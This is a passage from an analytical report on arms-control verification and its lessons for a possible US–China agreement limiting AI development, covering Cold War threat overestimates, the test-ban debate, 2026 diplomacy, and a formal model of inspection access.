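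How closely AI resembles these past cases also depends on the limit an agreement sets. Under the most permissive proposals, monitors would be looking for something closer to the large radar at Krasnoyarsk than to Biopreparat's hidden weapons work, but under the strictest, a forbidden training run could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Better algorithms would also shrink the sites over time, so inspectors would have to change where they looked. NPT inspections changed slowly after the discovery of Iraq's secret plants because each state had to accept an Additional Protocol separately, and some still have not. Baker therefore recommends giving AI inspectors flexible powers from the start, so they can look in new places without waiting for another treaty.

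## Why do security establishments plan for the worst case?

Monitors of arms agreements have missed some violations for a decade, but there have also been long periods in which nobody seems to have cheated. Defense and intelligence officials tend to pay more attention to the missed violations. Many of them practice worst-case planning, preparing for the most damaging thing a rival could do, regardless of how likely it is. They have a serious argument for doing so, and their institutions also reward it.

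### Capabilities and intentions

Security establishments plan for the worst case partly because a rival's capabilities are easier to observe than its intentions. Analysts can count many of a rival's weapons in satellite images, but the images don't show what it intends to do, and its intentions can change with a new leader or a crisis. A cautious planner therefore prepares for what the rival could do with the forces it has or might soon have.

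To a planner, underestimating a threat seems worse than overestimating it. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American intelligence officers during the Cold War thought that underestimating the Soviet threat could bring disaster and defeat, while overestimating it would bring only "over insurance." So they leaned toward the most plausible bad case. Garthoff writes that nobody directly asked whether American policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one.

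A government that plans for the worst case may refuse a treaty that it would sign if it weighed outcomes by probability. Suppose, as before, that a government gains 1 from mutual restraint, loses 10 from undetected cheating and gets zero from mutual racing. It sees a 10% chance that its rival will cheat, and an 80% chance that monitors would catch the cheating in time. If it weighs outcomes by probability, signing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.7, so it signs. If it plans strictly for the worst case, it compares only the worst result of each choice, which is −10 for signing and zero for refusing, so it refuses. Raising the detection probability to 99% would not change that refusal, because the loss of 10 would still be possible.

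Few officials are that strict. More commonly, officials give monitors credit for what they can detect but assume that the rival is certain to cheat. Under the condition for signing, this assumption also makes any imperfect verification look inadequate.

### The bomber and missile gaps

At a Soviet air display in 1955, ten Bison heavy bombers apparently flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, and Western observers thought they saw at least 20. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that analysts allowed for aircraft that were out of service and concluded that the Soviets might have 40. In March 1956, American intelligence agencies forecast 700 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The agencies admitted that their evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, and they filled the gaps by judging what Soviet leaders would think they needed.

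The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bison bombers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes and studies of Soviet factories helped correct the overestimate. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son and aide, records that the 1957 forecast for 1960 was 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers, and that a year later it was 100 to 200.

By then officials in Washington were worrying about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviets tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October, and American analysts responded by forecasting a rapid Soviet buildup.

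| Date of forecast | Subject | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | heavy bombers in mid-1959 | 700 | never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | ICBMs in mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| February 1960 | ICBMs in mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| December 1960, US Air Force only | ICBMs in mid-1965 | up to 1,200 | 209 |

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) attributes the error mainly to a lack of evidence. Before the first satellite photographs, the United States could not search most of the Soviet Union for missile sites, so analysts did not conclude from the lack of firm evidence that there were no missiles. In a February 1961 briefing note, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, wrote that they could have waited for better evidence before giving numbers for a less important weapon. Because the United States could not defend against this missile,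 they felt they had to make forecasts from weaker evidence.

The limited evidence could support opposite conclusions. The Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force analysts thought they had finished testing and were already deploying the missile, while the CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical problems. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviets had installed only a handful of their first, cumbersome ICBMs. They were waiting for a better model.

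American analysts also made large underestimates. In early 1960 they expected the Soviets to deploy about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but by mid-1964 there were 709. Garthoff blames a habit of judging Soviet needs by American priorities. Analysts concentrated on weapons that could reach the United States and found it hard to see why Moscow wanted so many aimed at Europe and Asia. Planning for the worst case against the United States therefore did not keep them from underestimating a threat to its allies.

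### Blame, secrecy and budgets

Officials have a personal reason to prefer overestimates of a threat, because they can lose their jobs if they miss an attack. The United States removed its army and navy commanders in Hawaii within two weeks of Pearl Harbor. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, an Israeli commission recommended dismissing the army's chief of staff and its head of military intelligence. An overestimate is harder to prove, because if a country arms against an attack that never comes, its officials can say that the arms prevented it.

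Secrecy protects security establishments' estimates from challenge. The White House could use U-2 photographs to turn down Air Force requests for more bombers, but it could not show the photographs to the public or most of Congress, so the argument over the bomber gap continued. Even within the government, some figures received little scrutiny until someone had a reason to question them. In January 1960 Khrushchev said the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 members, about 700,000 fewer than the latest American estimate. The CIA asked the American armed services to justify their figures in detail, and in many cases they could not. A new estimate found Khrushchev's number "substantially correct."

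Estimates also affect budgets, since a larger Soviet bomber force was an argument for a larger American one. Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts that supporters of air power had warned of a bomber gap since 1948 and campaigned harder for higher production after the 1955 display. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) shows a similar pattern in the missile forecasts that each agency had made a year earlier for mid-1961. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and ICBMs, expected 200 Soviet ICBMs. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected 50, and the CIA expected 150. But budgets cannot be the whole explanation, because the State Department's forecast was nearly as high as the Air Force's, even though the department did not buy missiles.

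### Team B

By the mid-1970s some critics thought that American intelligence had become too relaxed. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that analysts had predicted first that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that they would not substantially exceed it. Both predictions were wrong. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let three groups of outsiders examine the same secret data as the government's analysts. The group that studied Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

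Team B said in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organizers had deliberately chosen people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official consensus. After at most twelve weeks' work, the team concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. It also expected the Soviet Union to have produced perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number that year was 235, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The Space Review puts total production at almost 500, so Team B overestimated the pace of production more than the eventual total.

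Team B's reasoning about submarines is more relevant to verification. The Soviets were spending heavily on ways to find American missile submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had seen no such system in service. Team B found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

Under an agreement, this kind of reasoning would be a mistake. Let p be the chance that a rival has a hidden project, and d the chance that monitors find it if it exists. If they search and find nothing, the chance that the project exists becomes

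p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 50%. With poor monitors (d = 0.1), finding nothing only lowers it to 47%. With good monitors (d = 0.9), it falls to 9%. The analysts of the late 1950s were therefore right that finding no missiles proved little, given how much of the country they couldn't see. But in this calculation, a failed search always makes a hidden project less likely, even if only slightly. Officials who treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment will never find an inspection reassuring.

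The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the Team B exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The committee welcomed outside criticism and thought the teams on technical questions had done useful work, but it concluded that Team B's membership had predetermined the outcome. Senator Gary Hart added that worst-case analysis was valuable but should not be the mainstay of national estimates, which should also tell the president what was likely to happen. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended Team B's membership, saying that choosing dissenters was the point. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap.

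Moynihan's example is a good argument for competing teams, but the organizers appointed no team to argue that the official estimates were too high. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how Team B's view influenced later estimates of Soviet intentions. That view still has defenders, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the errors Team B criticized persist in American assessments.

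### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November and made more than 700 inspections in less than four months without finding the suspected stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the CIA sent to search the country after the invasion, found only some old munitions and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear program.

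A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, asking for evidence that Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction. They had reason to be suspicious, having missed so much of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, but in trying not to repeat that mistake they overestimated what Iraq had. The overestimate led to a war that killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis, a far greater harm than paying for unneeded protection.

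### Surprises that did happen

Supporters of worst-case planning can point to real surprises. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and the Soviets tested one the following month. In September 1962 American agencies judged that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba because that would be out of character. A U-2 photographed the missile sites four weeks later. The CIA's director, John McCone, had suspected missiles all along. In 1973 Israeli intelligence wrongly thought that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft. In the Cuban and Israeli cases, analysts misjudged what the opponent wanted because they reasoned from what a sensible opponent would want.

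Sputnik mainly surprised the public, although it often appears on such lists. Ryan and Keeley show in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the CIA had told President Eisenhower beforehand that a Soviet satellite was coming.

A list of surprises also leaves out the warnings that came to nothing. In December 1950, American agencies wrote that they could not rule out that the Soviet Union had already decided on a general war. Garthoff notes that estimates of the time usually placed the moment of danger 18 months to two years ahead, and kept moving it later as the years passed without an attack. We would have to count these false warnings along with the surprises to judge whether worst-case planning leads to better predictions.

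### How doubt becomes a veto

Fear of the worst case has the most influence when a treaty needs broad approval. In the United States, ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. Negotiators therefore have to satisfy the 34th most demanding senator on verification. Opponents need to show only that a rival could cheat.

*The Politics of Verification* (Gallagher 2003, first published in 1999) examines test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. Gallagher argues that the assumptions about verification that dominate American policy have shaped domestic debate in ways that make stable agreements harder to reach. Gallagher ran the Clinton administration's task force on the test ban treaty, according to the University of Maryland, and so was not a neutral observer. But Daley expects the same problem with AI, where domestic opponents could use any remaining uncertainty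 to demand more assurance. Supporters who promise better monitoring to win votes may unintentionally raise the standard by which senators judge the treaty.

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. It was the first arms control agreement the Senate had turned down in the nuclear age (Dannheisser, 1999, *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*). The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but no sensor network can detect every small one. According to the Arms Control Association, supporters admitted at the hearings that some low-yield tests might escape notice but said these would not be militarily significant. One senator who favored the treaty argued in the Congressional Record that nothing could be absolute, and that the question was whether the country would be better off with the treaty or without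 it.

Much of the technical argument concerned muffled tests. If a state sets off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to crush the surrounding rock, and the seismic waves are much weaker. The United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 and reduced the signal by a factor of about 70. With that reduction, an explosion of one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) would look like one of about 14 tons. Critics of the treaty feared that Russia or China could use the method to develop new weapons in secret.

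Muffling gets harder as the explosion gets larger. In salt about a kilometer deep, a one-kiloton test needs a cavity roughly 50 meters across, or about 65,000 cubic meters, and the volume needed rises in proportion to the yield. The tester also has to dispose of the excavated salt without attracting attention and keep radioactive gas from escaping. In 2002 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that, with the treaty's sensor network fully working, nobody could be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

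The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the question again in 2012. It found that in most of the northern hemisphere, a state that wanted no more than a 10% chance of detection would have to keep even a fully muffled test below one kiloton. It also judged that Russia and China would need several multi-kiloton tests to deploy strategic weapons very different from those they had already tested, and that monitors would probably detect such tests. These findings supported the treaty's defenders on the main point but left open the possibility of smaller secret tests. By then the Senate had gone 13 years without voting on the treaty again.

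Better sensors might not have changed the Senate's 1999 vote against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Former Defense Secretary James Schlesinger opposed the treaty because American weapons would become less reliable without testing, and the vote closely followed party lines. In the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999), Senator Joseph Biden said that the dispute was really about "ending the regime of arms control." But senators with different objections could all cite doubts about verification.

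Many of the treaty's opponents still wanted the United States to continue its own moratorium on testing, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). The country therefore kept the restraint the treaty would have imposed, but without the right to demand inspections of suspicious sites abroad, which begins only when the treaty comes into force. People who believed other states might cheat had fewer ways to catch them than the treaty would have provided.

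### Permanent losses and the worst case of racing

Security planners have a good reason not to go by averages, since good years do not make up for a loss from which a state cannot recover. A gamble that doubles a fortune nine times out of ten and otherwise destroys it increases the fortune by an average of 80% each time, but someone who takes it 20 times in a row has only a 12% chance of having anything left. Similarly, a state that accepts a 2% chance of permanent defeat every year has a 33% chance of suffering it within 20 years.

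A government could include this in an ordinary calculation by assigning a very large loss to undetected cheating, but the answer would then depend on small probabilities. In the earlier example with a loss 100 times the gain, raising the chance of cheating from 1% to 10% raised the required detection probability from 1% to 91%. No intelligence agency can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance that a rival will break a treaty it has not yet signed. Assuming the worst at least avoids false precision.

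But the same caution has to apply to refusing to sign. The strict planner refused because the worst result of refusing was zero, the score for mutual racing, which assumes that a race can only end in a draw. One side might instead win outright, or the race might lead to a war or to an AI system that nobody can control. Suppose the worst of these outcomes scores −20. Refusing could then end in −20, but so could signing, because an agreement that breaks down leads back to the race. Since the worst cases are equal, comparing them can't settle the matter, and the government has to estimate how likely the −20 outcome is under each choice.

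Cold War analysts often left the dangers of racing out of their estimates because they treated the Soviet threat as fixed. Garthoff points out that they almost never considered that Soviet programs might be a response to American ones. Interviews in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* suggest that the programs were partly a response. Soviet planners sought more ICBMs because they thought that the United States was trying to stay ahead and that failing to overtake it would leave "a serious negative gap in capabilities." Even after they had more ICBMs than the United States, they did not feel secure.

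In December 1960 US Air Force intelligence warned of a critical 24 months in which Moscow might use its missile advantage to force the United States to back down. The crisis came in Cuba in October 1962, after the United States had built up a large lead in ICBMs, and Moscow backed down. Garthoff attributes the crisis to Soviet weakness.

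## What have the United States and China said about being cheated?

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they did not agree to limit how capable AI may become. Fear of cheating could explain the lack of a limit, but so could doubts about how dangerous AI is, commercial interest, or one country's objection to where a limit would leave it relative to the other.

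To help separate these motives, we can ask whether perfect monitoring would resolve the objection in each public statement. Under the condition for signing, if monitors caught every violation in time, a government would sign as long as it gained anything from mutual restraint and saw some chance that its rival would comply. A government that would still refuse must have a reason other than fear of undetected cheating.

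### What the September talks produced

Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the first round took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

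Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes the two governments' published accounts of what they had agreed on AI, which are almost identical. They would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in or by November, and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China's State Council wrote "AI". Neither passage mentions inspections or a limit on training.

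Bessent gave more detail in a speech on November 10, covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House had not defined an incident. A week after Bessent's speech, nobody had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

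A notification system is worth having even with almost no verification. If China kept an incident secret, the United States would be no worse informed than without the system, so the loss from undetected cheating (L) is close to zero. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a similar point when he told Lim and Kok in September that the two sides only have to accept that they share vulnerabilities and do not have to establish strategic trust first.

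Verification would matter more after an alert. If a Chinese AI system broke into an American power company's network and Beijing reported it as an accident, Washington would want evidence that it was not a deliberate attack. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, includes consultation and review after each incident, which might supply some of that evidence.

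Earlier hotlines between the two countries have worked badly. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel was easily achievable but would do little to reduce competition. The channel is therefore weak evidence about whether either government would accept a limit.

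### American officials

Trump has mostly objected to restraint on AI for reasons other than Chinese cheating. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He sounded more open in early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

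Perfect monitoring would not persuade someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, because they see little to gain from mutual restraint. It would not persuade Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, either. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control." He would presumably object more to an agreement with international inspectors than to one without them.

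The fear of falling behind is harder to classify. If the United States adopts guardrails alone and China overtakes it, China has not cheated, because it promised nothing. A limit on both countries would address that fear, and the ability of monitors to detect a breach would matter only once that limit existed. Trump's remark in early November is compatible with such a limit, but his statement in Shenzhen is much less so.

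Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had attacked Anthropic's proposal for new AI laws as "regulatory capture," accusing the company of shaping rules for its own benefit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a personal scandal and returned later that month. Sacks presented the resignation as a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. Both remarks concern domestic rivals, and better detection of hidden data centers would not affect either.

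On September 8, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, publicly accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on answers from American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless." The firms had not broken an arms agreement, but an official who believes the accusation will probably expect China to cheat on one.

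So far Washington has used such suspicions mainly to justify tighter controls on technology. Days before Trump left for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Bessent's Treasury was therefore tightening controls on Chinese AI while preparing for talks with China on managing the risks together.

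Senators, who would have to approve a treaty, have heard a similar case for chip controls. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. This argument for slowing China applies whether or not China keeps its promises.

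### Company leaders who want to slow down

Some of the strongest American support for restraint comes from people who build AI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably.

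Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that others could verify promises to slow down. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible," while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

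Amodei therefore names verification as an obstacle to a deal with China, but not as the only one. In the same essay, he describes a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger for the US and the world," and says that pacing could give developers more time without sacrificing the American lead. Bauschard (2026) replied the next day in *The Race to What?* that Amodei had asserted this danger more than demonstrated it. He asked how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. They disagree about L, as defined earlier.

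The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on November 30. In it, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. None of these reasons is that China would break a promise, although the first would make anyone worry about it. He welcomes the incident channel and supports coordinating with China on safety, but insists on keeping export controls. With perfect monitoring, he might accept a joint slowdown, but his three reasons would still lead him to oppose a halt.

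In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of AI Futures Project objected on December 1 that Dario's essay gives international coordination little weight. Lifland thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown would probably need Chinese participation. Lifland would pause research now, partly to convince Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever the United States offered, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. For someone with Lifland's view of the danger, whether China would keep its word is close to decisive.

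### Chinese officials and scholars

China's public position is more favorable to joint safety measures than Trump's. During the September visit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, and he repeated this in Shenzhen. *Urgent* (2026), a September 26 report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue and the incident channel as points of consensus. It does not mention limits, inspections or American cheating.

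Beijing can support AI safety in general without agreeing to limit capabilities. According to Lim and Kok, China has objected to measures that could make it harder for it to catch up with the United States. George Chen, a partner at the Washington-based consultancy The Asia Group, told them in September that China saw America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. On this account, Beijing is more worried that Washington would use an agreement to stay ahead than that it would secretly break one.

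Chinese scholars have also focused on what the two countries can do without much trust. Sun wants them to start with named contacts, emergency procedures and a shared way of classifying incidents. These would help each side establish early in a crisis what had happened and what the other intended. A 2026 commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university center where Sun works, describes signs that the two countries are beginning to agree that AI safety is important, and points to laboratory leaders in both. It urges the governments to move quickly.

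Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American and Chinese authors, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries pursue shared commitments with more confidence that both were keeping them. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on November 24. The authors would begin by turning broad goals into specific claims that somebody could check. For example, a claim that a data center ran no training above 10^25 FLOP is easier to verify than a promise to develop AI carefully.

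They discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They also want research on verification tools that both countries can trust, since a device designed by one side may look like a spying tool to the other. They concede that some methods are much less mature than others, and that the two countries still have to find arrangements acceptable to both. The paper shows that some scholars on both sides see verification as a practical problem to work on, but it is not evidence that either government would accept the result.

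Beijing also has reason to wonder how long an American promise would last. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Trump's term ends in January 2029, and even the two countries' trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. Monitors could check whether the United States was complying today, but they couldn't tell Beijing whether the next president would withdraw.

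### Four explanations for the lack of a limit

| Explanation | Evidence from 2026 | Would perfect monitoring help? |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the danger | Trump's "hoax" remark | no |
| Commercial interest | chip sales and competition between AI companies | very little |
| Unequal positions | China's objection to limits on catching up, and American plans to stay ahead | no, and it could make agreement harder |
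| Distrust | American accusations against Chinese firms, and Amodei's concern about compliance | yes, except against open withdrawal |

Disbelief in the danger fits Trump's statements best. It fits China's less well, and it cannot explain why people who take the danger seriously disagree about a deal. Trump's views also shifted during the fall, so disbelief may not last as long as the other obstacles.

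Companies have different commercial interests. Huang and others who want to sell chips to China argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to do without American technology, and they play down the idea that self-improving AI would give one country a sudden lead. A strict limit on training would presumably reduce demand for their chips. AI companies compete for customers and investors, but several of their leaders have asked for a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his appeal. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that keeps it there. This is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it does not show that Amodei's fears are insincere.

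The two countries' unequal positions may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington strictly enforced its chip controls, the United States would have 12 times as much AI compute in 2027 as Chinese firms could use. By 2030 the ratio would fall to 5 if China's chip industry grew quickly, or rise to 17 if it grew slowly. Even if inspectors could detect any breach, a freeze on both countries' compute in 2027 would hold China at a twelfth of the American total, so a Chinese government that expected its chip industry to grow quickly would do better to wait.

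A common ceiling on the size of training runs would have the opposite effect, because China could eventually reach it and the American lead in training would disappear. Each government could therefore reject the other's preferred limit without suspecting any cheating. Better monitoring could harden China's objection to a freeze, because it would prevent China from catching up in secret. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, October 6, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

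Distrust is difficult to separate from this rivalry, because a government that is well ahead can survive some undetected violations, as American negotiators argued about missiles in the 1970s. An official who says that the United States must keep its lead may therefore be expressing distrust without mentioning it. Presidents who want a successful summit are also unlikely to tell each other on camera that they expect to be cheated, though their intelligence agencies may be blunter in private.

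Even so, both governments have given fear of cheating less weight than other motives in their public explanations. The Trump administration has mainly rejected international limits, and Beijing has mainly rejected being held in second place. Neither has proposed a capability limit and then dropped it because it could not verify compliance, as happened with underground nuclear tests in 1963. If Washington came to want a limit, distrust could quickly become the main obstacle, since the accusations of September 8 show how little some American agencies trust Chinese companies or the government behind them.

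The worry that the other side would cheat comes closest to being the real objection among people who already want restraint, such as Lifland and the employees who signed the July letter. Reliable monitoring would remove one of their main difficulties. The worry matters less to people who also want to keep China behind, regard international rules as a threat to sovereignty, or doubt the danger. For them it is an additional argument, and answering it would leave their position mostly unchanged.

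IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China before either side commits to a limit. This work offers a way to test whether a government objects only to being cheated or to the limit itself. A government worried only about cheating has good reason to support the work, but one that opposes the limit might prefer to leave the verification problem unsolved.

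## Does closer inspection calm the fear or add to it?

A government's attitude to verification is an imperfect guide to its motives. A government that intends to comply with a limit may still resist inspection, because inspectors looking for forbidden training runs could also learn things that would help their own country in a war or in business. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain the lack of agreements, because a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side look. They ask why states so often refuse, and argue that the main impediment to arms control is the risk of revealing such information.

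### Enough access, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors state B, which may secretly arm. In each period, A either takes costly action against B, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers to settle their disputes. If B accepts, it then decides whether to invest in arms. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A notices the attempt with probability d, which B can raise by admitting inspectors.

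A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict, so A can reward B for complying. Let R be the largest reward A can afford, and X how much better off B would be with the new arms than if A caught and punished it. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, B complies if

[λ + d(1 − λ)]R ≥ λX − k.

The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating. B loses it if the arms program succeeds, because the model assumes that A then finds out, or if A catches the attempt first. The right side is B's expected gain from arming. Rearranging gives the detection probability that A needs:

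d ≥ [(λX − k)/R − λ] / (1 − λ).

Suppose R is 10, X is 50 and k is 1. If a secret program has a 10% chance of success in each period, A needs a detection probability of at least 33%. If the chance of success is 15%, A needs at least 59%.

Access also has an upper limit. The more A learns about B's defenses, the more A could gain by attacking or outbuilding B. Beyond some level of access, no settlement can satisfy both sides, because A could exploit what it has learned and B could expel the inspectors and arm. A deal is possible only if A can be reassured with less access than that. Suppose access becomes too dangerous for B once it gives A more than a 50% chance of detection. With a 10% chance of success, any detection probability from 33% to 50% would support a deal. With a 15% chance, A needs at least 59%, so no safe level of access is enough. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show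 that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

If inspection revealed no other secrets, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. State A would learn of a breach at once and be at least as able to respond as if it had never signed. A long pause in AI development could make this assumption false, since a government that had stopped its own projects might be slower to catch up. The model also assumes that a newly armed state reveals its arms to gain bargaining power. A state with a secret AI system might not reveal it, and its rival would then need better monitoring than the formula suggests.

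### Palaces, shipyards and missile plants

The clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, but it was also helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Inspectors needed to visit his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

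Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, reasoning as if Iraq had little else to hide. An innocent government might also refuse to open a palace because it fears a coup. Suppose a guilty government always refuses and an innocent one that fears a coup refuses 80% of the time. A refusal should then raise a 50% suspicion of guilt only to 56%. If innocent governments refused just 10% of the time, a refusal should raise it to 91%.

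Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Checking armies and aircraft factories would have required inspection, and Britain refused because it did not want others to see how few supplies it had. The head of its navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard." If France had seen the shortage, it might have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. A state can therefore fear that inspection will expose its weakness as well as its advanced technology.

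The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the problem. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, which it later ruled out. In the second round, it proposed stationing inspectors at only one missile plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

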